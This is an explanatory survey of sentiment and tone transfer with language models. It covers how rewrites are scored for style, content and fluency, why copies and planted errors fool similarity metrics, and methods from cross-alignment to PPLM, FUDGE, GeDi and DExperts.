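# Changing the sentiment and emotional tone of language model text while preserving its content

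## Changing tone while keeping content: the task and its measures

Text style transfer means changing how a text sounds while keeping what it says, for example by making an angry post calm or a cold reply friendly. Today's programs for this are language models, which learn to produce text from a large body of human writing.

Changing tone can mean either of two tasks. In the first, a model writes something new in a tone set by the user or developer. For example, an assistant can be sympathetic or dry when it tells someone when a clinic closed. In the second, the model rewrites an existing text in another tone. Most standard measures assume there is an original to compare the result with, which is true only of rewriting. To check whether a warmer tone has changed the content of a new answer, an evaluator must either get a second answer to the same question in a different tone or check the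 answer against known facts.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The council" and only three words can come next: "closed" with a logit of 2, "shut" with 1 and "axed" with 0. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new logits for the next. Tone builds up word by word. "Axed" is harsher than "closed", although both report the same event, so anything that raises the logit of "axed" makes a harsher sentence more likely.

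A researcher can intervene in several places. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A prompt is the text that the model receives before it starts to write, such as an instruction to answer politely, and it affects the logits but not the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes anew for each input, between the prompt and the logits, and a researcher can add something to them while the model runs. A researcher can also leave the weights, prompt and activations alone and adjust the logits directly.

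### Facts, stance and feeling

What counts as "what a text says" is less obvious than it looks. Take a made-up sentence:

> Those clowns on the council shut Eastfield's only clinic on 3 May and dumped 400 patients on the street.

It states six facts: a clinic closed, the council closed it, it was in Eastfield, Eastfield had no other, the closure came on 3 May, and 400 patients lost their clinic. Its stance, the side it takes on a disputed question, is that the closure was wrong and the council is to blame. The feeling it expresses is anger, strong and mixed with contempt. ("On the street" is presumably a figure of speech. Read literally, it would add a seventh fact, about patients turned out of their beds, and a rewriter has to decide which reading is right.)

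A rewrite can change the feeling of a text without changing its stance. "The council should not have closed Eastfield's only clinic" keeps the objection without the anger. In the original, though, "clowns" and "dumped" express both the objection and the anger, so a rewriter who removes these words to make the text calmer also removes the objection.

Researchers disagree about whether changing a text's sentiment (its positive, negative or neutral attitude to its subject) also changes its content. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) use "style transfer" only for rewrites that paraphrase the original. They call changing sentiment "attribute transfer" because it changes the meaning, as when a restaurant review goes from bad to good and so reverses its stance. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*,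 Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) treat both together and require only that a rewrite preserve everything outside the requested change. This rule is more useful for emotional text, but it works only if someone has specified whether the stance is part of that change.

Some text has no neutral content to preserve. PAN, which runs competitions in text analysis, limited its contest *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025) to sentences that contain openly rude or obscene words but also some neutral content. It excluded sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hate towards a group where no neutral content can be found, so the contest's results do not extend to those kinds of text.

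The clinic sentence has plenty of neutral content. Suppose that somebody wants to neutralise it, which means to rewrite it with little or no emotion and with its facts intact. Here are four candidates:

1. An exact copy of the original.
2. The original with only the insult deleted: "The council shut Eastfield's only clinic on 3 May and dumped 400 patients on the street."
3. "A clinic has closed."
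4. "On 3 May the council closed Eastfield's only clinic, leaving 400 patients without one."

The copy leaves the tone unchanged. The version without the insult keeps the word "dumped" and is still angry, though it might pass as detoxification, which aims only to remove insults, obscenity and hate. "A clinic has closed" is calm but omits five of the six facts. The long calm version includes all six facts but loses the original stance.

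### Three measures and a joint score

A person can rank these four in a few seconds, but researchers who compare systems on thousands of sentences want a program to do it. According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), early work measured only style accuracy, or whether the output had the intended tone. Researchers added a measure of content when they noticed that a sentence could score high on accuracy but be about something else. They added a measure of fluency when they found that outputs that passed both tests were not always natural sentences.

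Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, who built a collection of hate speech with calmer rewrites, use all three in a typical form:

- Style accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier, a program trained to sort texts into categories, labels as having the wanted tone. In their case the wanted label is "non-toxic".
- Content preservation is the similarity of two embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts of similar meaning should have embeddings that point in similar directions. For an original with embedding $u$ and a rewrite with embedding $v$, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when the directions coincide.
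- Fluency is the share of outputs that a second classifier, trained on human judgements of grammatical acceptability, labels as acceptable.

The joint score comes from Krishna and colleagues. They multiply the three values for each sentence and then take the average over all $N$ sentences in the test:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathrm{ACC}(x)\cdot \mathrm{SIM}(x)\cdot \mathrm{FL}(x)$$

ACC is style accuracy, SIM is content preservation and FL is fluency. For a single sentence, ACC and FL are either 0 or 1, so a rewrite in the wrong tone scores zero, however well it preserves the content. Here are some invented scores for rewrites of the clinic sentence, with a neutral tone as the target.

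| Rewrite | Style accuracy | Content preservation | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Insult deleted | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| "A clinic has closed" | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Long calm version | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

Content preservation alone ranks the exact copy first. Style accuracy alone cannot distinguish "A clinic has closed" from the version that keeps all the facts, and fluency does not distinguish any of the outputs here. Multiplying the three scores ranks the outputs correctly, and the four products average 0.34. But a sentence that has lost nearly all its content still gets more than half the maximum score, because its content score is too high.

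The overall score also depends on whether the measures are combined before or after averaging. In a survey of 23 papers, Krishna and colleagues found only five that combined the measures at all, and some of those averaged each measure over the whole test first. To show the flaw in this, they built a deliberately useless system that copies its input about half the time and otherwise returns a random sentence in the target style. The copies raise the average content score, and the random sentences raise the average style score. On a test of formal and informal English, the geometric mean of the averages was 58.9 out of 100 for this system, against 58.7 and 58.5 for two of the best systems of the time. When the measures were multiplied for each sentence before averaging, the useless system scored 7.3 and the real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

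However, a copy does not always score near zero. PAN's contest used both an automatic formula and a language model fine-tuned on human ratings to score rewrites. Averaged over nine languages, the language model's scores were 0.43 for unchanged copies of the toxic input, 0.56 for inputs with words from a list of toxic terms deleted, and 0.82 for rewrites by people. Published scores of rewriting systems are hard to interpret without such baselines. On this scale, a system that scores 0.5 does worse than simply deleting the listed words.

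A classifier used to measure style accuracy may respond to the facts as well as the wording. Inoshita (2026), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control*, had a language model rewrite 800 news items in milder words and measured the combined probability of anger, fear and surprise before and after. It fell by about a fifth for sport, business and science but barely changed for world news (0.659 before, 0.660 after). Inoshita attributes this to words such as "explosion" and "attack" that are indispensable to the report. A classifier trained to detect negative sentiment might likewise fail the calm clinic sentence just because four hundred people without a clinic is bad news in any wording.

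### Why a copy looks faithful

Embedding similarity is highest when nothing has changed. Replacing "dumped 400 patients on the street" with calmer words lowers the score, but so does getting the number of patients wrong, and the score alone can't be used to distinguish the two. Pauli and colleagues point out that such measures don't account for the requested change of style, so content scores fall as the style moves further from the original.

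On five older sets of system outputs, cosine similarity correlated at 0.62 on average with human ratings of content (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). Pauli and colleagues suspected that this was because the good outputs in those sets happened to stay close to the source and the bad ones happened to stray. They therefore made a test set of 500 rewrites that reverses this pattern. Each source sentence has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that changes less but contains a deliberate error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the bad rewrite keeps most of the wording but replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady.

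On this set, the correlation for cosine similarity fell to 0.01. For rewrites that changed sentiment it was −0.50, so the measure tended to score the wrong sentence higher. The language model Llama 3 70B reached a correlation of 0.82 when given the source, the target style and the rewrite and asked to rate content preservation from 1 to 5. The set was designed to expose this fault in cosine similarity, so everyday outputs would probably not give a correlation as low as 0.01. Still, the result shows that the respectable correlations in older work are weak evidence of whether the measure can detect errors.

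*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) reports a similar result from a much larger test. An embedding model was given 8,327 originals, each with a faithful rewrite in another style and a near-copy with one wrong fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. In 99.58% of cases the model placed the near-copy closer to the original. Mean similarity to the original was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. Some of that gap is due to length, because the faithful rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals, and the gap grew with the expansion. But the gap remained in the quarter of cases with the least expansion. The experiment covers only one small model. The originals came from sources such as Wikipedia and abstracts of scientific papers, but another language model wrote both the faithful rewrites and the near-copies, and no one measured by hand how often it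 made mistakes. Further training on such examples raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) found evidence on the other side in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, which compared automatic scores with human judgements of 20 detoxification systems in nine languages. They had expected plain similarity between input and output to do badly, and proposed a mixture that weights it at 0.4 and similarity to a human rewrite at 0.6. Yet in five of the languages, plain similarity agreed best with the human raters. In six of the nine, the mixture agreed with the raters better than any of six prompted language models did. That is hard to reconcile with the test set with planted errors, on which Llama 3 performed clearly best. The most likely explanation is that real detoxification systems mostly swap a few words, so closeness to the source is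 a fair guide to faithfulness. Protasov and colleagues also suggest that the raters themselves may have favoured outputs close to the source. For rewriting that changes a whole sentence, as neutralising the clinic sentence does, the planted errors are the more relevant test.

### Checking entailment in both directions

Another way to compare two texts is to check whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. An entailment classifier labels each pair "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Here "neutral" means that the second text neither follows from the first nor conflicts with it, not that its tone is neutral.

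The usual test checks whether the rewrite follows from the original, which helps detect added content. If a rewrite of the clinic sentence added that the council wanted to save money, the label should be "neutral", because the original gives no motive. This happened in Inoshita's news experiment. When the model only toned down the wording, 95.1% of the rewrites followed from the original. When it also had to append a sentence of background, 27.8% did, and 68.6% were labelled "neutral".

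But "A clinic has closed" also follows from the original, so it passes. Adeola explains why using sets. Let $F(T)$ be the set of facts that a text $T$ states. A rewrite $R$ follows from an original $O$ when every fact in the rewrite is also in the original, or $F(R) \subseteq F(O)$, and a rewrite can satisfy this by stating hardly anything. Equal content requires $F(R) = F(O)$. The 95.1% is therefore good evidence that the calmer news items invented little, but it doesn't measure what they left out.

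Running the test in reverse too, from the rewrite to the original, exposes omissions. Nobody could infer 3 May or the 400 patients from "A clinic has closed". *Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (2021) states the requirement as "all and only" the information of the source, and measures it with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the rewrite that the original supports, and recall is the share of the original that the rewrite retains. For "A clinic has closed", precision is 1 and recall, counted in facts, is 1/6. Their plain average is 0.58, but their harmonic mean, which that paper uses, is 0.29 because it stays low if either number is low. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of rewritten scientific papers, checks factual consistency in both directions but reports the less strict plain mean.

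Two-way checking also creates a new problem for emotional text. The long calm version does not entail the original either, because nothing in it implies that the councillors are clowns. A strict test on whole sentences would therefore fail the best of the four rewrites along with the worst. Running the backward test on the list of facts instead of the original sentence avoids this. The long calm version supports all six facts, while "A clinic has closed" supports one. Tests with checkable facts work on the same principle. *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing* (2023) uses a simpler version of this idea, adding to a two-way entailment score a separate count of how many important entities from the source sentence remain. That count would detect a missing "Eastfield", but not a swap of the clinic and the council.

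Prompted language models can apply such rules without a formula if someone writes the rules down. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which deals with biased sentences from Wikipedia, instructs its judge to score bias removal, factual preservation and tone separately, and to give no credit for a fix that works by dropping essential facts. Under that rule, "A clinic has closed" fails. The long calm version passes, and its preservation score would not reflect the loss of the author's objection to the closure, because that score measures factual content.

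## Turning negative sentences positive without paired examples (from 2017)

The obvious way to train a rewriter is to give it thousands of sentences, each paired with a version in another tone, but in 2017 researchers rarely had such pairs. They did have huge numbers of sentences with star ratings from review sites, so they tried to train rewriters on two unpaired collections, one positive and one negative. This approach assumes that sentiment can be separated from the rest of a sentence, so that a program can change the sentiment and leave the rest in place.

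### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a model that did seem to store sentiment separately. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character), without sentiment labels. The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units, and the value of one unit, the "sentiment neuron", followed the sentiment of the text. On IMDB film reviews, a simple cut-off on this unit separated positive from negative reviews with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so the one unit held nearly all the network's information about sentiment.

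They then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced a complaint about a blank package that ended "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) later applied the same technique to fake reviews.

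The positive and negative samples were about different products, though, and nobody asked the network to rewrite a positive review as a negative one. The experiment shows that one number can control sentiment, but it doesn't test whether the content stays the same when the sentiment changes.

### Cross-alignment

A month later, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, took on rewriting itself. They used 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews, and gave every sentence the sentiment of its review's star rating. They assumed that the two collections discuss the same things in the same proportions and differ only in sentiment. Their system, a cross-aligned autoencoder, works like this:

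1. An encoder network turns a sentence and its sentiment label into a list of numbers, $z$, which should represent only the content.
2. A generator network takes $z$ with the original label and tries to rebuild the original sentence. The reconstruction loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$, is large when the rebuilt sentence is wrong.
3. The generator also takes $z$ with the opposite label, which gives the rewritten sentence.
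4. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to distinguish rewrites from real sentences. One compares real positive sentences with negative ones made positive, and the other does the reverse.

Training adjusts the encoder and generator to minimise

$$L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda\,(L_{\text{adv}_1} + L_{\text{adv}_2})$$

where the two $L_{\text{adv}}$ terms are the discriminators' errors and $\lambda$, set to 1, is their weight. The minus sign rewards rewrites that the discriminators mistake for real sentences.

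No part of this formula compares a rewrite with its source sentence. The discriminators only check that the rewrites, as a group, resemble real sentences of the target sentiment. The system turned "consistently slow" into "consistently fast", but it also turned "i love the ladies here!" into "i hate the doctor here!", which is a plausible negative sentence but is about a different person.

Shen and colleagues asked judges whether each rewrite was "semantically equivalent to the source sentence with an opposite sentiment". Their system succeeded on 41.5% of the 500 test sentences, against 41.0% for an earlier system guided by a sentiment classifier, a difference of two or three sentences. The earlier system got the sentiment right more often (70.8% against 62.6%), but Shen and colleagues observed that it often did so by writing an entirely new sentence.

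The method had more success at decoding a cipher, where form and content are separate because each code word stands for one English word with the same meaning. Changing sentiment is different because a word like "slow" has no positive equivalent that keeps its meaning. Shen and colleagues replaced every word in a set of reviews with a code word and trained the system to recover the English without matched pairs. It scored 57.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. A simpler version that aligned only $z$ scored 7.2.

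### Delete, retrieve, generate

Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, used a much simpler idea: a few phrases usually carry the sentiment, so a program can find them by counting. For a phrase $u$ and a sentiment $v$, with $v'$ as the opposite sentiment, they calculate the salience

$$s(u,v) = \frac{\text{count}(u, D_v) + \lambda}{\text{count}(u, D_{v'}) + \lambda}$$

Here $D_v$ is the collection of sentences with sentiment $v$. The smoothing term $\lambda$, set to 1, prevents division by zero and stops rare phrases from getting huge scores. On Yelp, a phrase of up to four words counts as a marker of a sentiment if its salience is above 15. A phrase that never occurs in positive sentences must occur at least 15 times in negative ones to count as a negative marker.

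Take the short review "The soup was bland and cold", with invented counts:

| Word | In negative sentences | In positive sentences | Salience for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 40 | 44 | 41/45 = 0.91 |
| bland | 63 | 3 | 64/4 = 16 |
| cold | 47 | 11 | 48/12 = 4 |

Only "bland" passes the threshold, so the program deletes it and treats "The soup was … and cold" as the content. It then searches the positive sentences for one with similar content, perhaps "The soup was delicious", and takes the marker "delicious" from it. Matching by content helps the program find a suitable marker, since sentences about soup are more likely to contain "delicious" than "friendly". A neural network then combines the content and the new marker into a sentence, such as "The soup was delicious and cold".

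That result is odd because "cold" is a complaint about soup but praise for beer, and the counts combine both uses. Lowering the threshold to 3 would remove "cold" too, but then the rewrite would lose a fact about the soup. Li and colleagues use the threshold to balance content against sentiment. When the program deletes more phrases, the output matches the target sentiment better but keeps less of the original.

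The final network, also trained without pairs, learns to rebuild real sentences from their own content and markers. If the markers were always exact, it would learn only to paste them back in, so Li and colleagues replaced each marker, with a probability of 0.1, with a slightly different one of the same sentiment, such as "very rude" for "was very rude". The network then had to learn to fit the markers to the words around them.

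They paid crowdworkers to rate outputs from 1 to 5 for grammar, content and match with the target sentiment, and counted an output as successful if it scored 4 or 5 on all three. These are the results for 400 Yelp sentences:

| System | Grammar | Content | Target sentiment | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 14% |
| Return the retrieved sentence unchanged | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 25% |
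| Swap the markers, no neural network | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 21% |
| Delete, retrieve and generate | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Rewrites by people | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 75% |

The autoencoder scored 14% here and 41.5% in its own paper, but the two tests differ. Li and colleagues also required good grammar, and they found that raters judge a sentence largely against the others shown with it. Returning another customer's sentence scored 25%, which suggests that restaurant reviews are repetitive enough for one customer's sentence to pass as a rewrite of another's. Even the best system failed on most sentences. On Amazon reviews it succeeded 29% of the time, though people succeeded only 44% of the time.

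### Offensive posts

Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018), in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, were the first to apply such methods to offensive posts. They used a classifier to sort millions of short texts from Twitter and Reddit into offensive and inoffensive, then trained a network to convert one kind into the other. To preserve content, they also trained the network to turn each rewrite back into the original, adding to the loss when it failed.

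The same classifier labeled over 99.5% of the rewrites inoffensive on both sites, against 87.66% (Reddit) and 95.36% (Twitter) for the cross-aligned autoencoder. Content scores were also higher. But the outputs were less fluent, partly because the network often replaced a swear word with "big" regardless of context. This works in "what a big circus this is", but "you 're big pathetic" is ungrammatical and still an insult. Melnyk and colleagues acknowledge that the methods work only when changing or removing a few words solves the problem, and don't handle ordinary words used offensively. In *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (2020), Tran, Zhang and Soleymani limited which words a system could use in its rewrites and got better human ratings than earlier systems.

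### Replacing words to change an emotion

Emotion transfer involves more categories than positive and negative. In *Challenges in Emotion Style Transfer*, Helbig, Troiano and Klinger (2020) tried to rewrite tweets to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. They chose word replacement because it lets a researcher see exactly what changed. The technique goes back at least to a 2008 program by Guerini, Stock and Strapparava.

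Their program first selects words that matter to an emotion classifier. It then finds possible replacements in a thesaurus or among words with similar embeddings, and scores every resulting sentence $s'$ against the original $s$ for the target emotion $\hat e$:

$$f(s,s',\hat e) = \lambda_1\,\text{emo}(s',\hat e) + \lambda_2\,\text{sim}(s,s') + \lambda_3\,\text{flu}(s')$$

The three terms measure emotion, similarity to the original and fluency, and their weights add up to 1. In one example, "This soul-crushing drudgery plagues him" becomes "This fulfilling job motivates him".

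When the program chose sentences by emotion alone, the target emotion had an average probability of 0.56 to 0.58 over 1,000 tweets with replacements from embeddings, compared with about 0.37 with replacements from the thesaurus. Two annotators compared outputs for 100 tweets and preferred the embedding versions for emotion and the thesaurus versions for content. Helbig and colleagues concluded that the more a system changes the emotion, the less content it preserves. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since it comes from only two annotators and one family of methods, but their examples suggest why the rule might hold. To make "love watching my daughter be so excited around christmas" angry, the program changed "love" to "detest" and "excited" to "annoyed", which changed both the parent's attitude and the child's mood.

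Some sentences contain no emotional words. The program's joyful version of "My grandmother died" was "my family rededicated". The sadness comes from the event, so no choice of synonyms can make the sentence joyful.

### Does reversing the sentiment reverse the meaning?

"The food was awful" and "the food was great" make opposite claims. A diner who wrote the first would not accept the second as a rewrite, even though it keeps the word "food".

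Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018) make this objection in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, using the sentences "this place has great candy" and "this place has awful candy". They consider the two sentences the same in style but different in meaning. They propose that style should be independent of meaning, so that a writer can express any information in any style. Formality meets this condition, since a writer can say formally or informally that the candy is awful, but sentiment does not, because a writer cannot say so positively.

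They also consider the defence that "this place has candy" is the content and "great" is the style. On that view, "this place has cotton candy" keeps all the content and is neutral in tone. A score that adds content and style might then rank it above "that fella sells awful caramels" as a negative version of the original, even though only the second sentence is negative.

Defenders can reply that the topic and details survive. Li and colleagues define content as whatever does not depend on the sentiment, such as which aspects of a restaurant a review discusses. Preserving this content is enough for some purposes. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* gives the example of deliberately reversing the verdicts in film reviews, which can teach a classifier that "horror" is not in itself a negative word.

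The reply fails if a reader wants to know what the customer thought, because the rewrite reverses the customer's opinion. Often it changes the facts too. One of Li and colleagues' systems turned "really slow and lazy service" into "great and quick service", and the speed of service is a fact a diner could check with a watch. Another turned a husband's sandwich that "he loved" into one that "was too dry". The original doesn't mention dryness, but a negative review needs a complaint, so the system added one.

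### Scores that left out the reversal

The usual ways of measuring content made this problem hard to see. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) asked three raters to judge how well rewritten Yelp sentences preserved content, ignoring changes of style. The raters barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.173, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.297 when Mir and colleagues replaced the sentiment words in both the original and rewritten sentences with a placeholder. Masking these words makes the task clearer, but it also hides the reversal of opinion. "The food was awful" and "the food was great" become identical, so a rewrite can get a perfect content score while expressing the opposite opinion.

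Mir and colleagues also tested three systems at several settings, including the cross-aligned autoencoder and delete-retrieve-generate. In all three, content preservation and naturalness tended to fall as the change of sentiment grew stronger, so comparing systems at only one setting each can make two similar ones look very different. *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) found that scores also varied by chance when researchers retrained the same system, enough that the error margins of some competing systems overlapped.

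Comparing outputs with human rewrites favours unchanged copies of the input, as embedding similarity does. *The Daunting Task* reports that on 1,000 Yelp sentences, unchanged copies scored 31.4 BLEU against the human rewrites, while the best system scored 22.5. It also argues that Yelp is unusually easy because a simple classifier can pick out the sentiment words. On other datasets, a system may confuse style with subject matter. For example, a system asked to modernise a Dickensian sentence about Oliver at a gathering in York might produce one about Karl at a party in LA.

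### Lowering the intensity instead

A rewrite can be faithful when it lowers the intensity of an opinion, but not when it reverses the opinion. Changing "the food was awful" to "the food was poor" keeps the customer's dislike, and the new sentence follows from the original because awful food is also poor food. "The food was great" contradicts the original. Softening also doesn't require the rewriter to invent reasons for a new opinion, as with the dry sandwich. It does lose some information, because "poor" doesn't convey how bad the food was.

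Helbig and colleagues similarly proposed making intensity a separate part of the score, because their program tended to choose the most extreme emotional words available, regardless of how strong the original was. They did not test this proposal. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey, suggests that changing one emotion into another may be possible only at certain levels of intensity. It also proposes removing emotion from arguments to isolate their factual core.

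Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, also aimed to make text more positive, but without reversing its meaning. They collected 8,349 sentence pairs in which the second sentence offers a more positive perspective without contradicting the first. This avoids the false claim that the food was great, but unlike lowering the intensity, it adds a perspective that the writer did not express.

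Lowering the intensity has a limit too. A program can replace "awful" with "poor", but "My grandmother died" is already plain, and the only way to make it much less sad is to leave out the death.

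## Controlling sentiment while the text is being generated (from 2019)

By 2019, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 could continue almost any opening in fluent English, but users had little control over the tone. Retraining a large model for each tone was expensive. Decoding control instead leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the probabilities of the next word as the model writes. Most early experiments gave a model a few opening words and judged how it continued, so there was no original content to preserve. Losing content became a problem again when researchers used the same methods to rewrite existing text.

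### Following a classifier's gradient

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which attaches a small sentiment classifier to GPT-2. The classifier was trained on labelled film reviews and has roughly a thousand adjustable numbers per attribute, compared with 345 million in the language model. Because the classifier takes the language model's activations as input, a program can calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most raise the classifier's score for, say, positive sentiment.

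PPLM repeats three steps for every word:

1. The model processes the text so far and stores a set of activations, $H_t$, which it uses to predict later words. The classifier estimates the probability that the text has the wanted attribute $a$.
2. The program moves a correction, $\Delta H_t$, a small step along the gradient. The correction starts at zero, and the program usually makes 3 to 10 of these updates:

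$$\Delta H_t^{\text{new}} = \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

3. The model computes new word probabilities from $H_t + \Delta H_t$, and the program draws the next word.

Here $g$ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the correction most quickly raises the logarithm of the classifier's probability for $a$. The step size is $\alpha$, and the denominator keeps steep gradients from causing huge steps, to a degree set by the constant $\gamma$. Without further limits, the text soon scores well with the classifier but stops making sense. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for straying from the unmodified model's probabilities, and drew each word from a weighted geometric mean of the modified and unmodified probabilities.

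They tested the method on 15 openings, such as "The potato", and asked people to judge the sentiment and fluency of the results:

| Version | Intended sentiment | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several samples | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates, one sample | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient updates, best of several samples | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Generating several continuations and keeping the one with the best classifier score worked as well as using the gradient, and did not reduce fluency. The gradient was worth using only when combined with this selection.

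The outputs often differed in content as well as tone. Given the opening "The chicken", the positive version praised a moist, well-sauced dish, while the negative version turned "chicken" into "chickenpox" and warned about the flu season.

### Reweighting words with Bayes' rule

Two later methods, GeDi and FUDGE, leave the activations alone. They multiply each candidate word's probability by the probability that the text will have the wanted tone if that word comes next. The justification is Bayes' rule, which Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write as

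$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\;P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the candidate word and $x_{1:i-1}$ is the text so far. The last factor is the language model's ordinary probability, and the one before it comes from a classifier. The sign $\propto$ means that the program rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the model had written "The council" and gave "closed", "shut" and "axed" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a classifier puts the chance of a calm sentence at 0.8 after "closed", 0.5 after "shut" and 0.1 after "axed", multiplying each word's probability by that chance and rescaling gives about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.01. The harsh word "axed" becomes very unlikely, and the sentence still reports the same event.

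FUDGE's classifier has to classify unfinished text. Yang and Klein cut each training text off at every possible point and labelled every fragment with the property of the complete text, so the classifier learned to predict that property from an unfinished text. To save time, the classifier scores only the 200 most likely next words.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a second language model as the classifier. They trained it to write in either of two classes, such as positive and negative, depending on a label at the start. The program asks how probable the text so far is under each label and applies Bayes' rule:

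$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}}{\sum_{c'} P(c')\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c')^{\alpha/t}}$$

Here $c$ is the wanted class, and the sum covers both classes. The exponent, a learned number $\alpha$ divided by the length $t$, makes the estimate more stable for texts of different lengths. The program then multiplies the main model's probability for each word by $P(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$, with $\omega$ above 1 to strengthen the effect. The guide needs two runs, one per label, to cover the whole vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate word. Krause and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation about ten-thousandfold.

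Comparing two classes also cancels out much of the guide's subject matter. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both labels, so the comparison does little to favor the word. Krause and colleagues tested this on 50 openings of book chapters. When the guide wrote the continuations itself, human raters thought 61% of the positive ones and 65% of the negative ones resembled film reviews. When it only guided GPT-2, the figures were 2% and 7%. On a five-point scale of positivity, GPT-2 alone scored 3.18. GeDi scored 3.65 when steering toward positive text and 1.98 when steering toward negative text, compared with 3.53 and 2.62 for PPLM.

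In the one experiment that required preserving meaning, Yang and Klein used FUDGE to make a model translate informal Spanish into more formal English. The formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and BLEU against reference translations rose from 16.98 to 17.96. Passing the ordinary translations through a separate formality rewriter raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87. FUDGE probably kept the meaning better because the translation model's own probabilities, which depend on the Spanish sentence, still influenced every word choice. But the gain in formality was small, and many of the changes only corrected punctuation or capital letters. The result also may not apply to sentiment, since a sentence can become more formal without making a different claim.

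### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three language models directly. The base model writes the text. A second model, the expert, has had further training on text with the wanted property, and a third, the anti-expert, on text with the unwanted one. At each step all three process the text so far and compute logits for the next word. The new logits are

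$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

where $z$ comes from the base model, $z^{+}$ from the expert and $z^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies the base probability of each word by $(P^{+}/P^{-})^{\alpha}$ and rescales. Before applying it, Liu and colleagues discard the words that the base model rates least likely, so that the other two models cannot bring in a word that makes no sense in the context.

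Suppose a model has written "The service was" and only three words can come next. The expert was trained on positive reviews and the anti-expert on negative ones, and $\alpha$ is 1.

| Next word | Base logit | Expert − anti-expert | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| slow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| poor | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

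The text will probably be milder, but the most likely word now makes a different claim. "Terrible" could refer to a rude waiter or a long wait, but "slow" means that the customer had to wait, which is false if the food came quickly and the waiter was rude. "Slow" moved to first place only because the expert and anti-expert gave it equal logits while "terrible" lost two points. The formula doesn't represent what happened in the restaurant or what must stay true. In the council example, the candidate words happened to report the same event, so reweighting them didn't change what was reported.

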